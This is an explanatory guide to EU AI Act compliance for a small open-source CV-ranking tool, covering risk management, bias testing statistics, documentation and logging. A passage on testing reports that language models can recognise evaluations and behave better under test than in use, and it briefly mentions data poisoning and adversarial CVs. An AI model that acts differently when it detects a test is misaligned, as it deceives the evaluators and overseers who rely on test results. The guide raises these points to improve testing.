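Cost-benefit reasoning is more controversial for rights than for physical safety. People accept some risk from a lift because they also ride in it, but a woman whom the ranker wrongly rejects gets no benefit from the time it saves the firm. On this view, a provider should not weigh her right to equal treatment against its own convenience. EU law partly supports this view, since the Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on rights only if they are necessary and proportionate and leave the essence of the right intact.

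Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) make a related objection in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, arguing that the EU conflates trustworthy AI with AI whose risks are acceptable. Their main subject is public trust, not whether rights can be traded off. But they also criticise the proposal for leaving risk assessment to developers, and want more participation, as The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023) explains. That criticism is especially strong for rights, because the maintainers have no particular authority to decide how much unfairness job applicants should put up with.

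One reply is that every hiring method sometimes treats people unfairly, including a recruiter reading every CV. Banning all residual risk to rights would therefore ban hiring tools, and the method they replaced might be worse. Another reply is that accepting a risk under Article 9 does not make the harm lawful. If the ranker discriminates, a rejected applicant can still rely on discrimination law, even if the risk was recorded as acceptable in the register.

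Both replies are good reasons to accept the chance of an unknown error after a serious search, but they do not justify keeping a known disadvantage for women because fixing it would take another month. The comparison with human recruiters also needs evidence, because a provider cannot claim to have improved on the firm's earlier hiring without having measured it.

Involving the people affected would help with the question of authority, and a small project can do this on a limited scale. The maintainers could show the register to a few job seekers and a trade union before deciding. Article 9 does not require this, and job seekers might disagree with each other, but the maintainers would at least hear from people who bear the risk.

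It is less clear whether applicants could rely on Article 9 itself in court. Schuett left open whether the proposed version of the article was meant to protect individuals or only to organise the provider's work. The answer could affect claims for damages in some Member States.

### The quality management system

Risk management is part of the quality management system, a set of written procedures that every provider of a high-risk system needs. The European Commission's *Article 17* lists 13 aspects of the quality management system, including a strategy for complying with the Act; procedures for design, testing and data; monitoring and incident reports; record-keeping; and a statement of who is responsible for what.

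This is a long list for two people, although many entries could be short. The statement of responsibilities could reuse the rule from their NIST target profile that both maintainers must approve a release. The data procedures need more thought because they have to cover everything from collecting old CVs to deleting them.

The Digital Omnibus made two changes that help small providers. Article 17 already required procedures in proportion to the provider's size, and it now names small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and somewhat larger firms. All SMEs without partner or linked enterprises can also now follow a simplified version of some elements, which was previously available only to microenterprises. The Commission has to write guidelines on which elements qualify. The maintainers became subject to the duty by selling support, but doing so probably also makes them a microenterprise,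 which would let them use the simplified version. Neither change lowers the level of protection the system has to reach.

The *Quality management system guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisory agency, offers practical, non-binding recommendations for a first draft. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the European Commission has also announced guidelines on the high-risk requirements themselves.

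### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers owe an assessment of their own before they first use a high-risk system. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces the list of who has to do it:

- public bodies and private entities that provide public services, for Annex III systems other than those in critical infrastructure;
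- any deployer of a system for credit scoring, or for pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance.

The 40-person firm does not have to do the assessment if it sells office furniture, but a town council using the same ranker does. A private nursing home might have to as well, because Recital 96 lists healthcare and social services among the areas where private entities can provide public services. The rule does not seem to require that the AI itself deliver the service, so using it to hire nurses could be enough.

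The deployer describes how it will use the system, for how long and how often, who could be affected and what harm they might suffer. It also describes its arrangements for human oversight and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. Since the Digital Omnibus, it can include or refer to relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment it has already done. The AI Office must provide a template questionnaire. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out key elements for a model assessment.

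This assessment can catch problems that a provider cannot see. The maintainers do not know that the council's only recruiter is on leave until March, or that half the applicants in town went to schools that don't appear in the ranker's training data. But Article 27 does not set a level of risk above which the council must not use the ranker, so a council could describe a serious risk accurately, notify the authority and use it anyway, unless another rule prevented it.

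Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, argue that AI can affect rights beyond the 23 that the Act identifies, so a deployer that considers only those may miss others. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 is a minimum standard that national authorities may exceed, whereas providers' duties are fully harmonised. If that is right, the same council might face a stricter assessment in one country than in another, while the maintainers' duties would be the same in both.

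### What carries over from the NIST framework

A team that has worked through the four NIST functions already has much of the material for Article 9.

| NIST function | What carries over | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Named roles, review dates, list of applicable laws | Freedom to choose topics: Article 17 sets 13 |
| Map | Description of purpose and users, list of possible harms | Harm to the organisation itself, which Article 9 does not cover |
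| Measure | Test methods and results | Freedom to skip tests: Article 9 requires testing before release, against metrics and thresholds set in advance |
| Manage | Responses to risks, record of what remains | The free choice among responses, because Article 9 puts design first |

Schuett expected European standards to resemble international ones and thought the NIST framework, then still a draft, could serve as a rough guide in the meantime. But a provider that follows the NIST framework is not presumed to comply with the Act.

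The maintainers can keep a single risk register and mark the rows that fall under Article 9. A row about losing donations after a bad news story would stay unmarked, and they should not let a low score on that row offset a high score for a risk to applicants.

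## Testing a system before release

A risk register records what a provider expects its measures to achieve, and testing shows whether they work. Under Article 9(6) to (8) of the AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, the provider of a high-risk system must test it before release. The tests must help the provider choose the right risk measures, and they must ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements. The provider must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.

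A metric is what the provider measures, such as the share of CVs that the two maintainers' applicant ranker cannot read. A threshold is the worst result the provider will accept. The Act does not define "probabilistic", but the word probably reflects that AI systems make some mistakes, so a provider can only promise an error rate. A careful provider would also state how sure it wants to be, as in "The ranker fails on fewer than 1% of CVs, with 95% confidence."

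### Requirements without numbers

The Act itself contains no figure for an acceptable error rate or an acceptable amount of bias.

| Provision | What the provider has to do | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9(8) | Test against metrics and thresholds set in advance | Which metrics to use and where to set the thresholds |
| Article 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine them for bias | How representative the data must be, and how much bias is too much |
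| Article 15 | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Which level is appropriate |

Under *Recital 74* of the EU AI Act, the appropriate level of accuracy depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. A provider whose tool makes twice as many mistakes as comparable products would therefore have difficulty showing that its accuracy is appropriate. The provider must also state the accuracy metrics and levels in the instructions for use, so customers can compare products.

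The aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act does not clearly define the three terms in its title. Accuracy is the hardest to define for a system that ranks job applicants, because somebody has to decide which applicants really were suitable. If the maintainers use past recruiters' choices as the correct answers, a system that copies those recruiters' prejudices will score as highly accurate. A better test would have several experienced recruiters assess the same CVs with names and career gaps hidden, although they will sometimes disagree.

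Robustness means the system copes with errors, faults and inconsistencies. The maintainers can test it by changing details that should not matter, such as the date format or the order of sections in a CV, and counting how often an applicant's rank moves by more than a few places.

Cybersecurity concerns deliberate attacks. The European Commission's *Article 15* mentions poisoning of data or models, adversarial examples and breaches of confidentiality. Someone could poison the ranker by adding fake hiring records to its training data, or submit an adversarial example, a CV altered to exploit a weakness in the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST taxonomy of attacks and defences, sorts attacks by features such as the stage at which they happen and what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A small team could use these features to decide which attacks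 to try first.

Under the Digital Omnibus, a high-risk system counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15 if it also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, and meets that law's conditions. The provider still has to show accuracy and robustness separately.

Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, so more detail on measurement may come (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions on both subjects. Harmonised standards could settle some measurement methods, but they are unlikely to remove the need for judgement. *Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists the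 suitability of accuracy thresholds among the points that need a contextual assessment rather than a yes-or-no answer.

### Data quality and the rule on sensitive data

Article 10 applies to the data a provider uses for training, validation (tuning the model during development) and testing. If a system involves no training, the requirements apply only to the test data. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system, so hiring records from Dublin may be a poor basis for ranking applicants in Athens.

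The provider must record where the data came from and why they were originally collected, and check the data for gaps and for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It must then take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

Bias tests often need sensitive data, but EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on that list, so the maintainers can compare women with men under the ordinary data protection rules. They need a further legal basis to compare ethnic groups, or applicants with and without a disability.

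Article 4a, which the Digital Omnibus added in place of a narrower rule in Article 10, supplies that basis. A provider of a high-risk system may use special categories of data only as far as "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The Commission had proposed a looser condition, but Parliament and the Council restored strict necessity, as Cooley reports. Under Article 4a, the provider must:

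- show that other data, including invented or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- limit re-use of the data, protect them with measures such as pseudonyms, and control who sees them;
- keep other parties from receiving or accessing the data;
- delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- record why using the data was strictly necessary.

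Because of the ban on access by other parties, the 40-person firm probably should not email the maintainers any records it holds of applicants' disabilities. But Article 4a also allows deployers to look for bias under the same conditions, so the firm could run the maintainers' test script on its own computers and send back only the totals, provided the groups are large enough that nobody can recognise an individual.

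Providers and deployers of systems outside the high-risk tier can also use Article 4a, but it does not require them to test. According to the recitals, the permission applies before the high-risk requirements do so that providers can prepare by finding and fixing bias. The maintainers therefore do not have to wait until December 2027 to use it.

### What NIST adds

The Measure function of the NIST framework addresses many of the same issues. Under Measure 2.5, a team shows that its system is valid and reliable and documents how far the results apply beyond the conditions in which it developed the system. Measure 2.7 covers security and Measure 2.11 covers bias. NIST doesn't set pass marks either. Its *SI measurement and evaluation* explains that each characteristic of trustworthy AI needs its own set of measurements and that context is crucial. NIST also runs an online collection of metrics,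 methods and tools matched to those characteristics, but including a tool there is not an endorsement.

In August 2026 NIST published a draft method for designing tests, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2). TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation", the usual US term for checking that a system works and suits its purpose. A team designs its own combination of tests, like the events in a decathlon. Marks (2026) lists the draft's four stages in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*. The second column applies them to the ranker.

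| Stage | What the maintainers might do |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organize | Write down what they need to know: does the ranker place suitable women below suitable men, and do recruiters notice its mistakes? |
| Define and construct | Choose metrics and thresholds, then design a run on old applications and a practice session with recruiters |
| Apply and measure | Carry out both tests and keep all the results, including the bad ones |
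| Synthesize and interrogate | Decide what the results support, what remains untested and whether to release |

In the draft's vocabulary, "Events" and "Tools" produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the team wants to measure. A small project can follow the four stages without using these terms.

The main benefit is that the team decides what it wants to learn before it chooses a test. Teams often start with whatever test is available and then look for something it might prove. Marks, a risk consultant, suggests that anyone relying on a result ask what the team wanted to learn, why it chose those measurements, what assumptions or limits affected the outcome, and what it did not test. An employer could send the maintainers these questions in a single email.

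Marks sees the draft's flexibility as part of its value and warns against turning it into a checklist. That is fair for test design, but it leaves the same gap in thresholds as in the main framework. The comment period closed on 6 October 2026, and the final version may differ.

### A gap between men and women

Suppose the maintainers want to check the retrained ranker on real applications. On invented CVs, qualified women reached the shortlist at 95% of the men's rate. The firm asks past applicants for permission to use their documents, and 400 men and 300 women agree. The ranker shortlists 120 of the men (30%) and 63 of the women (21%), so the women's rate is 70% of the men's.

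Chance alone could produce some gap, even if the ranker treated both groups the same. To estimate how much, the maintainers first combine the groups: 183 of 700 applicants, or 26.1%, reached the shortlist. They then calculate the standard error, the typical size of a gap due to chance:

√(0.261 × 0.739 × (1/400 + 1/300)) ≈ 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points

The 9-point gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, a multiple called the z-score. If there were no underlying difference, a gap at least this big in either direction would turn up in about 7 of 1,000 such tests. Researchers commonly treat a z-score beyond about 2 as statistically significant, so chance is a poor explanation for this gap.

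The z-score depends on the number of applicants as well as the size of the gap. With the same percentages but only 100 men and 100 women, it would be about 1.5, and chance would be a plausible explanation. With 50,000 in each group, a gap between 30% and 29% would give a z-score of about 3.5, even though the difference would be small in practice. The maintainers should therefore report the ratio with a confidence interval, which in the original example runs from about 0.54 to 0.91 at the 95% level.

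A significant gap still does not show what caused it. The applicants might have applied for different jobs, as in this breakdown:

| Job | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 90 of 200 (45%) | 27 of 60 (45%) |
| Bookkeeping | 30 of 200 (15%) | 36 of 240 (15%) |
| Both | 120 of 400 (30%) | 63 of 300 (21%) |

Within each job, the ranker shortlists men and women at the same rate. The overall gap arises because most of the women applied for the job with the shorter shortlist. If the gap had remained within each job, the maintainers would have had a much stronger reason to suspect the ranker of bias. Equal rates do not fully rule out bias, since the women who applied might have been better qualified than the men.

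### The four-fifths rule and EU law

Testers often compare such a ratio with the US four-fifths rule. Under guidelines they adopted in 1978, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring method disadvantages the group with the lower rate. A ratio of 0.70 is a warning sign because it falls below that threshold.

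The guidelines allow exceptions to the rule. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. An employer can also defend a method that has an adverse impact by showing that it is related to the job. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the law on adverse impact, so the rule now has less weight with them.

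Under Directive 2006/54/EC, on equal treatment of men and women at work, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify the criterion by a legitimate aim and the means of achieving that aim are appropriate and necessary. Courts consider statistics, but EU law has no four-fifths rule or other fixed ratio that decides the case.

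In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice compared how a British rule affected men and women. The rule let employees claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition, a ratio of 0.89. The Court thought these figures did not, on their face, show a considerable difference, but added that a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted over a long period.

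A ratio of 0.85 would therefore pass the four-fifths rule but could still be unlawful in the EU, and a ratio of 0.70 could be lawful if the firm could justify it. The z-score is only a test of whether chance could plausibly explain the difference in selection rates. If a rejected woman used the figures to establish a presumption of discrimination, the firm would have to prove that it had not discriminated.

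Whatever happens in her case, the AI Act also requires the maintainers to investigate the gap under Article 10 and, if the ranker is causing it, to reduce the risk under Article 9.

### What a test with no failures proves

A system can have a failure rate above zero even if no failures appear in a test. If the maintainers give the ranker 300 CVs in unusual layouts and it reads them all correctly, the true failure rate for such CVs could still be about 1%. Writing "no known failures" in the instructions could therefore mislead users.

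If the ranker failed on a share *p* of such CVs, the chance of no failures in 300 independent tests would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the maintainers can rule out only failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same upper limit, about 3/*n* after *n* tests without a failure.

The register in the last section recorded that the ranker could not read 3 of 1,000 test CVs. If that is the true rate, a test of 300 CVs would miss the fault about 40% of the time. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the maintainers would need to test about 3,000 CVs without a failure.

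The rule works only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the maintainers made all 300 CVs from ten templates, they may have little more evidence than ten tests would give. A small project can seldom run enough tests for rare and severe failures, so it should rely more on safeguards, such as the register's separate list of unreadable files.

### How a good result can mislead

**Unrepresentative data** can make a system look better or worse than it is. The invented CVs gave a ratio of 95% and the real ones 70%, possibly because the people who wrote the invented ones gave both groups similar careers. The real CVs may also be unrepresentative, because people who let a firm reuse their documents may differ from those who refuse. Testing on CVs that were also in the training data is a more basic mistake, because it mostly measures how well the ranker has memorized them.

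**Choosing the threshold afterwards** is tempting because fairness has several reasonable metrics. The maintainers could compare shortlisting rates for all applicants, rates for qualified applicants only, or average ranks, and then publish whichever looks best. The opposite mistake is to test many groups and treat every significant gap as real. If they ran 20 independent comparisons on an unbiased ranker, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level would be about 64%. Open-source projects can easily address the first problem by committing the test plan to their public repository before running the tests, which gives everyone a dated record.

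Benchmarks may not measure what the law requires. A language model's score on general knowledge questions reveals little about whether it summarises CVs fairly. According to the news site Executive Gov, NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and notes that the two can differ. In a separate draft, also reported by Executive Gov, NIST cautions that benchmarks do not suit every evaluation.

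That draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". A network of government AI institutes completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Because these practices are so new, small projects cannot reasonably expect their own tests to be beyond dispute.

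Benchmarks are particularly weak at measuring how people behave. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends combining them with red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. It also recommends that testers look beyond immediate outputs to later effects, such as changes in users' behaviour. In the ranker's case, recruiters might read every CV in the first week but only the top five by the third month, a change that a one-hour test would miss.

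Language models are more likely than simple rankers to **recognise a test**. A model that does so may behave better in the test than in real use, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars emitted less when their software detected an emissions check. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models could tell test material from real interactions much better than chance, though not as well as the study's human comparison group. Those models are now old, and newer ones may be better at it.

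If the maintainers add a language model to summarise CVs, they should test it on realistic files that avoid obvious signs of a test, such as applicants called "Test Person 1". Even realistic files cannot prove that the model will behave the same way after release, so the maintainers also need to monitor it in use.

### Benchmarks built on the Act

Researchers have tried to turn the Act's general requirements into tests that anyone can run. The best-known early attempt, *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann et al., 2024), derives technical requirements from the Act's principles, matches them with existing benchmarks and tests 12 large language models. It finds that the models have shortcomings in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness, and that some of the benchmarks are inadequate.

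COMPL-AI gives developers a concrete starting point and shows where a model is weaker than others. Its scores do not show whether a system complies with the Act, because the Act sets no pass mark and the researchers decided for themselves how to turn the legal text into benchmarks. Another reason is that COMPL-AI tests models, while the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 apply to high-risk systems with a particular purpose. A model with a good fairness score could still rank job applicants unfairly if a developer gave it poor instructions.

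*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi et al., 2025) compared about 195,000 questions from existing benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies that matter under the Act's rules for the largest models. Most of the relevant questions dealt with false statements and unreliable performance, and none tested whether a model could evade human oversight. The researchers used a language model to classify the questions, so individual classifications may be wrong, but such errors are unlikely to explain why it found no questions about evading oversight.

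Neither study would help the maintainers much today, because their ranker is not a language model. Their own test on 700 applications has faults, but it is closer to what Articles 10 and 15 require of them.

### Testing on real applicants

Some questions, such as whether recruiters overrule the ranker when they should, need a trial in actual use. Article 60 allows providers to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before release, alone or with a future deployer. The Digital Omnibus extended this option from Annex III systems to many regulated products.

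Running the ranker on old applications probably does not count as real-world testing, because nobody's chances of a job depend on the result. A month's trial on new applicants would. Its main conditions are:

- The provider submits a test plan to the market surveillance authority, obtains its approval and registers the test.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months, with one possible extension of up to six more.
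- Participants give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving reasons.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output.

Consent is a weak safeguard in hiring because applicants may worry that refusing will count against them. The firm would have to give those who refuse an equally good route to the job and keep every vacancy open until a person had read all the CVs, since it could hardly reverse a rejection after someone else had started work.

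This is a lot of administration for two volunteers. The maintainers could answer many of the same questions, with less risk to applicants, by running a trial in which recruiters see the ranker's list only after their decisions are final. This might still count as real-world testing, so the maintainers should ask the authority before they start. They could also apply to a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which an authority supervises the development and testing of new systems. Each Member State must have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, either alone or jointly with other Member States.

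## Writing the documentation and keeping records

A provider must be able to show an authority how it built its system, what it tested and what it found. The AI Act requires three kinds of record for a high-risk system.

| Record | Main readers | When it is due | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Authorities and notified bodies | Before release, then kept up to date | Ten years after release |
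| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Deployers | With the system | Ten years, as part of the technical documentation |
| Event logs (Articles 12 and 19) | Whoever monitors the system | Automatically, during use | At least six months |

Notified bodies are the independent organisations that carry out third-party conformity assessments. The Digital Omnibus amended Article 11 but did not change the articles on logs, instructions and retention. All of these articles apply to the applicant ranker from 2 December 2027.

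### What goes into the technical documentation

The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the technical documentation to show that the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, clearly enough for an authority to assess compliance. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum content in nine items. A provider can leave out parts that do not apply, such as photographs of a product's markings when the product is a download.

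| Item | In plain words | For the ranker |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | What the system is for, who provides it, which version it is, what it runs on and what users see | A shortlisting tool for office jobs, version 3.2, with a picture of the ranked list |
| 2. Development | How the provider designed, trained, tested and secured it | Source of the hiring records, choice of factors, test reports |
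| 3. Performance and control | What it can and cannot do, its accuracy for particular groups, what could go wrong and how people oversee it | Shortlisting rates for women and men, and the design of the review page |
| 4. Metrics | Why the chosen measures suit this system | Why the maintainers compare shortlisting rates among qualified applicants |
| 5. Risk management | The process under Article 9 | The risk register and its review dates |
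| 6. Changes | What the provider has changed over the system's life | Removal of career gaps as a factor |
| 7. Standards | Which harmonised standards the provider followed, or what it did instead | The maintainers' own methods, if the standards are still missing |
| 8. Declaration of conformity | A copy of the provider's formal statement that the system complies | One short document |
| 9. Monitoring | How the provider will check performance after release | The plan for collecting results from the firm |

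The second item takes the most work because it has eight parts:

- the development steps, including any pre-trained models or tools from others;
- the system's logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them;
- the architecture and the computing power used;
- the training data, including where they came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them;
- an assessment of the human oversight the system needs;
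- any changes the provider has already planned;
- the tests, with their data, metrics, logs and reports;
- the cybersecurity measures.

The part on planned changes can save work later, because a change that the provider planned in the initial conformity assessment does not count as a substantial modification. If the maintainers intend to retrain the ranker every January, they should describe how they will do it and which tests the new version must pass.

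The responsible persons must date and sign the test reports. Annex IV does not specify what kind of signature counts. A cryptographically signed entry in the project's public repository would at least show who approved a report and make later changes visible.

### The simplified form for small firms

Small and medium-sized enterprises may provide the Annex IV information "in a simplified manner", and the Digital Omnibus extended this option to somewhat larger firms. The Commission must create a form for this, and firms that choose the option must use it. Notified bodies must accept the form.

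The Commission does not appear to have issued the form as of early December 2026, and Article 11 sets no deadline for it. Another template that the Act requires, for fundamental rights impact assessments, was still a draft in November, when the Commission asked for comments in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

Small firms cannot use their right to simplified documentation until the form exists. The form will probably shorten the answers more than it reduces the number of questions, since the simplified route still covers the elements of Annex IV. The maintainers would therefore do better to start now with short notes under the nine headings and move them into the form later than to wait for it. AESIA's *Technical documentation guideline* explains what the documentation should contain and how to retain it, so it can help with a first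 draft.

### Instructions for use

The instructions for use are written for the deployer, who may have no technical training. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires them to be concise, complete, correct and clear. They cover some of the same subjects as the technical documentation, including the intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. They must also give the provider's contact details and state what hardware the system needs, how long the system is expected to last and how often it needs maintenance. Where relevant, they explain how to collect and read the logs.

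Precise instructions matter because a deployer has to follow them. The recruiter at the 40-person firm can follow "Open every CV before rejecting the applicant", and an authority could later check whether the firm did it, whereas "Use the ranking responsibly" doesn't specify any action.

A provider cannot use the instructions to disclaim the system's obvious use. Many open projects warn that their software is not intended for production. If the maintainers added such a warning while selling support to an employer, it would contradict their sales material, which also helps determine the intended purpose.

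Here is how the maintainers might describe the intended purpose. Details that have not appeared in earlier examples are invented.

> The ranker helps small firms shortlist applicants for office jobs. It reads CVs in English, scores each one's similarity to the CVs of people past recruiters chose, and lists the applications by score. A recruiter reads each CV and makes the decision. The ranker is not intended for rejecting applicants automatically, for jobs outside an office, or for decisions about current staff.

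The next paragraph covers known limits, on the assumption that the gap between men and women in the test on real applications disappeared when applicants were compared within each job.

> The ranker learned from past hiring decisions and can repeat recruiters' prejudices. In a test on invented CVs, 70% of qualified women and 74% of qualified men reached the shortlist. On 700 real applications to one firm, 21% of women and 30% of men reached it, but women and men had equal rates within each of the two jobs. The maintainers have not tested the effects of age, ethnicity or disability. The ranker could not read 3 of 1,000 test CVs, and it lists such files separately for a person to open. The score measures how similar an applicant is to past hires and does not predict how well they would do the job.

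An employer may find the second paragraph discouraging, but Article 13 requires providers to disclose known circumstances that could lead to risks to fundamental rights. The figures are also more useful to a recruiter than a general warning that AI can be biased.

### What a log has to record

A log is a record of events that a system writes automatically while it runs. Article 12, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires the log to cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after release, and helping the deployer monitor its operation.

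The Act lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Other providers have to decide which events to log. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, a guide for engineers, suggests recording inputs, outputs, timestamps and changes made by users, and deciding who may see the logs.

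One entry in the ranker's log could look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2028, 10:42 |
| Software and model version | 3.2 |
| Vacancy | V-118 |
| Application | A-2207 |
| File readable | Yes |
| Score and rank | 71, 14th of 52 |
| Reason shown | One of five lower-ranked CVs added to the review |
| Recruiter's action | Opened CV for 50 seconds, moved applicant to shortlist |
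| Errors | None |

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging only what the software did is not enough where people and AI work together, since many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. Many developers would still stop after the score and rank, because those fields describe what the software did. Article 12 does not explicitly require a record of the recruiter's actions. But the second risk in the maintainers' register is that recruiters reject low-ranked applicants without reading their CVs, and the maintainers can detect this from the log only if it records whether anyone opened the CVs.

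The maintainers have to build the logging function, but the ranker runs on the firm's computers. A provider must keep logs only if they are under its control, so here Article 26(6) requires the firm to keep them. If the maintainers later offered the ranker as an online service, they would probably have to keep logs too.

### When logs conflict with data protection

A log can easily turn into a second archive of job applications. EU data protection law lets an organisation keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a specific purpose, and applicants can sometimes have their data deleted. The AI Act does not override these rules. According to the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 19's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

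*Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, in the Mishcon de Reya copy, lists what a provider must keep for ten years: the technical documentation, the quality management documents, the declaration of conformity, and any decisions or approved changes from a notified body. The list does not include logs, so a firm that stored every applicant's score for ten years because it thought the AI Act required it would be misreading the law.

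The entry above avoids part of the conflict by using an application number instead of a name and leaving out the CV. The number is still personal data while the firm can link it to someone, but a leaked log would reveal much less. Once the firm deletes the CV, though, nobody can rerun the ranker to find out why an applicant came 14th. Logging the main reasons for each score would help, but would put parts of the CV back into the log.

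The log also contains data about the recruiter. At a firm with only one recruiter, removing the name would do little to hide their identity. The firm should decide in advance to use the log to check oversight, not to measure how fast the recruiter works. It should also find out whether national law requires it to inform or consult staff.

Official advice may eventually settle some of these questions. The Commission has planned joint guidelines with the European Data Protection Board on how the two sets of rules interact, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

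### Facts that only the firm has

The maintainers are responsible for the technical documentation, but they cannot observe the ranker in use.

| Subject | What the maintainers can supply | What only the firm knows |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The uses they designed for and ruled out | The vacancies it actually uses the ranker for |
| Data | The source of the training records | How its own applicants differ from those records |
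| Accuracy | Results of their own tests | Shortlisting rates among its applicants |
| Oversight | What the review page shows | Who reviews the list, and how much time they have |
| Problems | Known faults | Complaints from applicants, and the logs |

Most of Annex IV concerns the left-hand column, so the maintainers can write a first version without the firm. They will need the firm's help to keep items 3 and 9 accurate. Their support contract could require the firm to report errors and send monthly totals, such as how many women and men applied for each job and how many of each reached the shortlist. Totals would usually be enough, and the maintainers would not have to receive anyone's CV.

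### Reusing records from the NIST framework

The NIST framework also calls for a lot of documentation, and a team that has already written it can copy much of the content into an Annex IV file.

| NIST output | Where it fits in Annex IV | What the maintainers still have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, users and setting (Map 1.1) | Item 1 | Version, hardware and form of release |
| Libraries and datasets from others (Govern 6.1) | Item 2 | How they used or changed each one, and how they cleaned the data |
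| Validity and fairness tests (Measure 2.5 and 2.11) | Items 2 and 3 | Test logs, dates and signatures |
| Limits of the system's knowledge, and oversight (Map 2.2) | Item 3 | Features that help recruiters interpret a score |
| Choice of metrics (Measure 1.1) | Item 4 | Why these metrics suit a hiring tool |
| Responses and remaining risks (Manage 1.3 and 1.4) | Item 5 | Evidence that they tried design changes before warnings |

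The NIST framework has no equivalent of the AI Act's declaration of conformity or list of harmonised standards. NIST's record of untested risks is especially worth copying, although a provider preparing a file for a regulator may be tempted to leave it out.

### How complete are model cards and data sheets?

Open projects already publish some of this information in model cards and datasheets. Annex IV mentions datasheets as a way to describe training data, so a good one can go into the file as it is. A model card leaves larger gaps because it describes only the model, not the whole system. The ranker's card, for example, would not normally cover the review page, the risk register or the monitoring plan.

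In practice, many model cards contain little information. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as of October 2022. Fewer than half (32,111) had a model card, but these accounted for about 90% of downloads. The researchers then searched the cards for standard sections.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
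|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The search relied on keywords, so it may have missed cards that discussed limits under an unusual heading. Even so, developers clearly wrote more about how they made a model than about where it fails. The evaluation sections also tended to report a single result for the whole test set. That would not satisfy Annex IV, which requires providers to report accuracy for the specific groups on whom they intend the system to be used.

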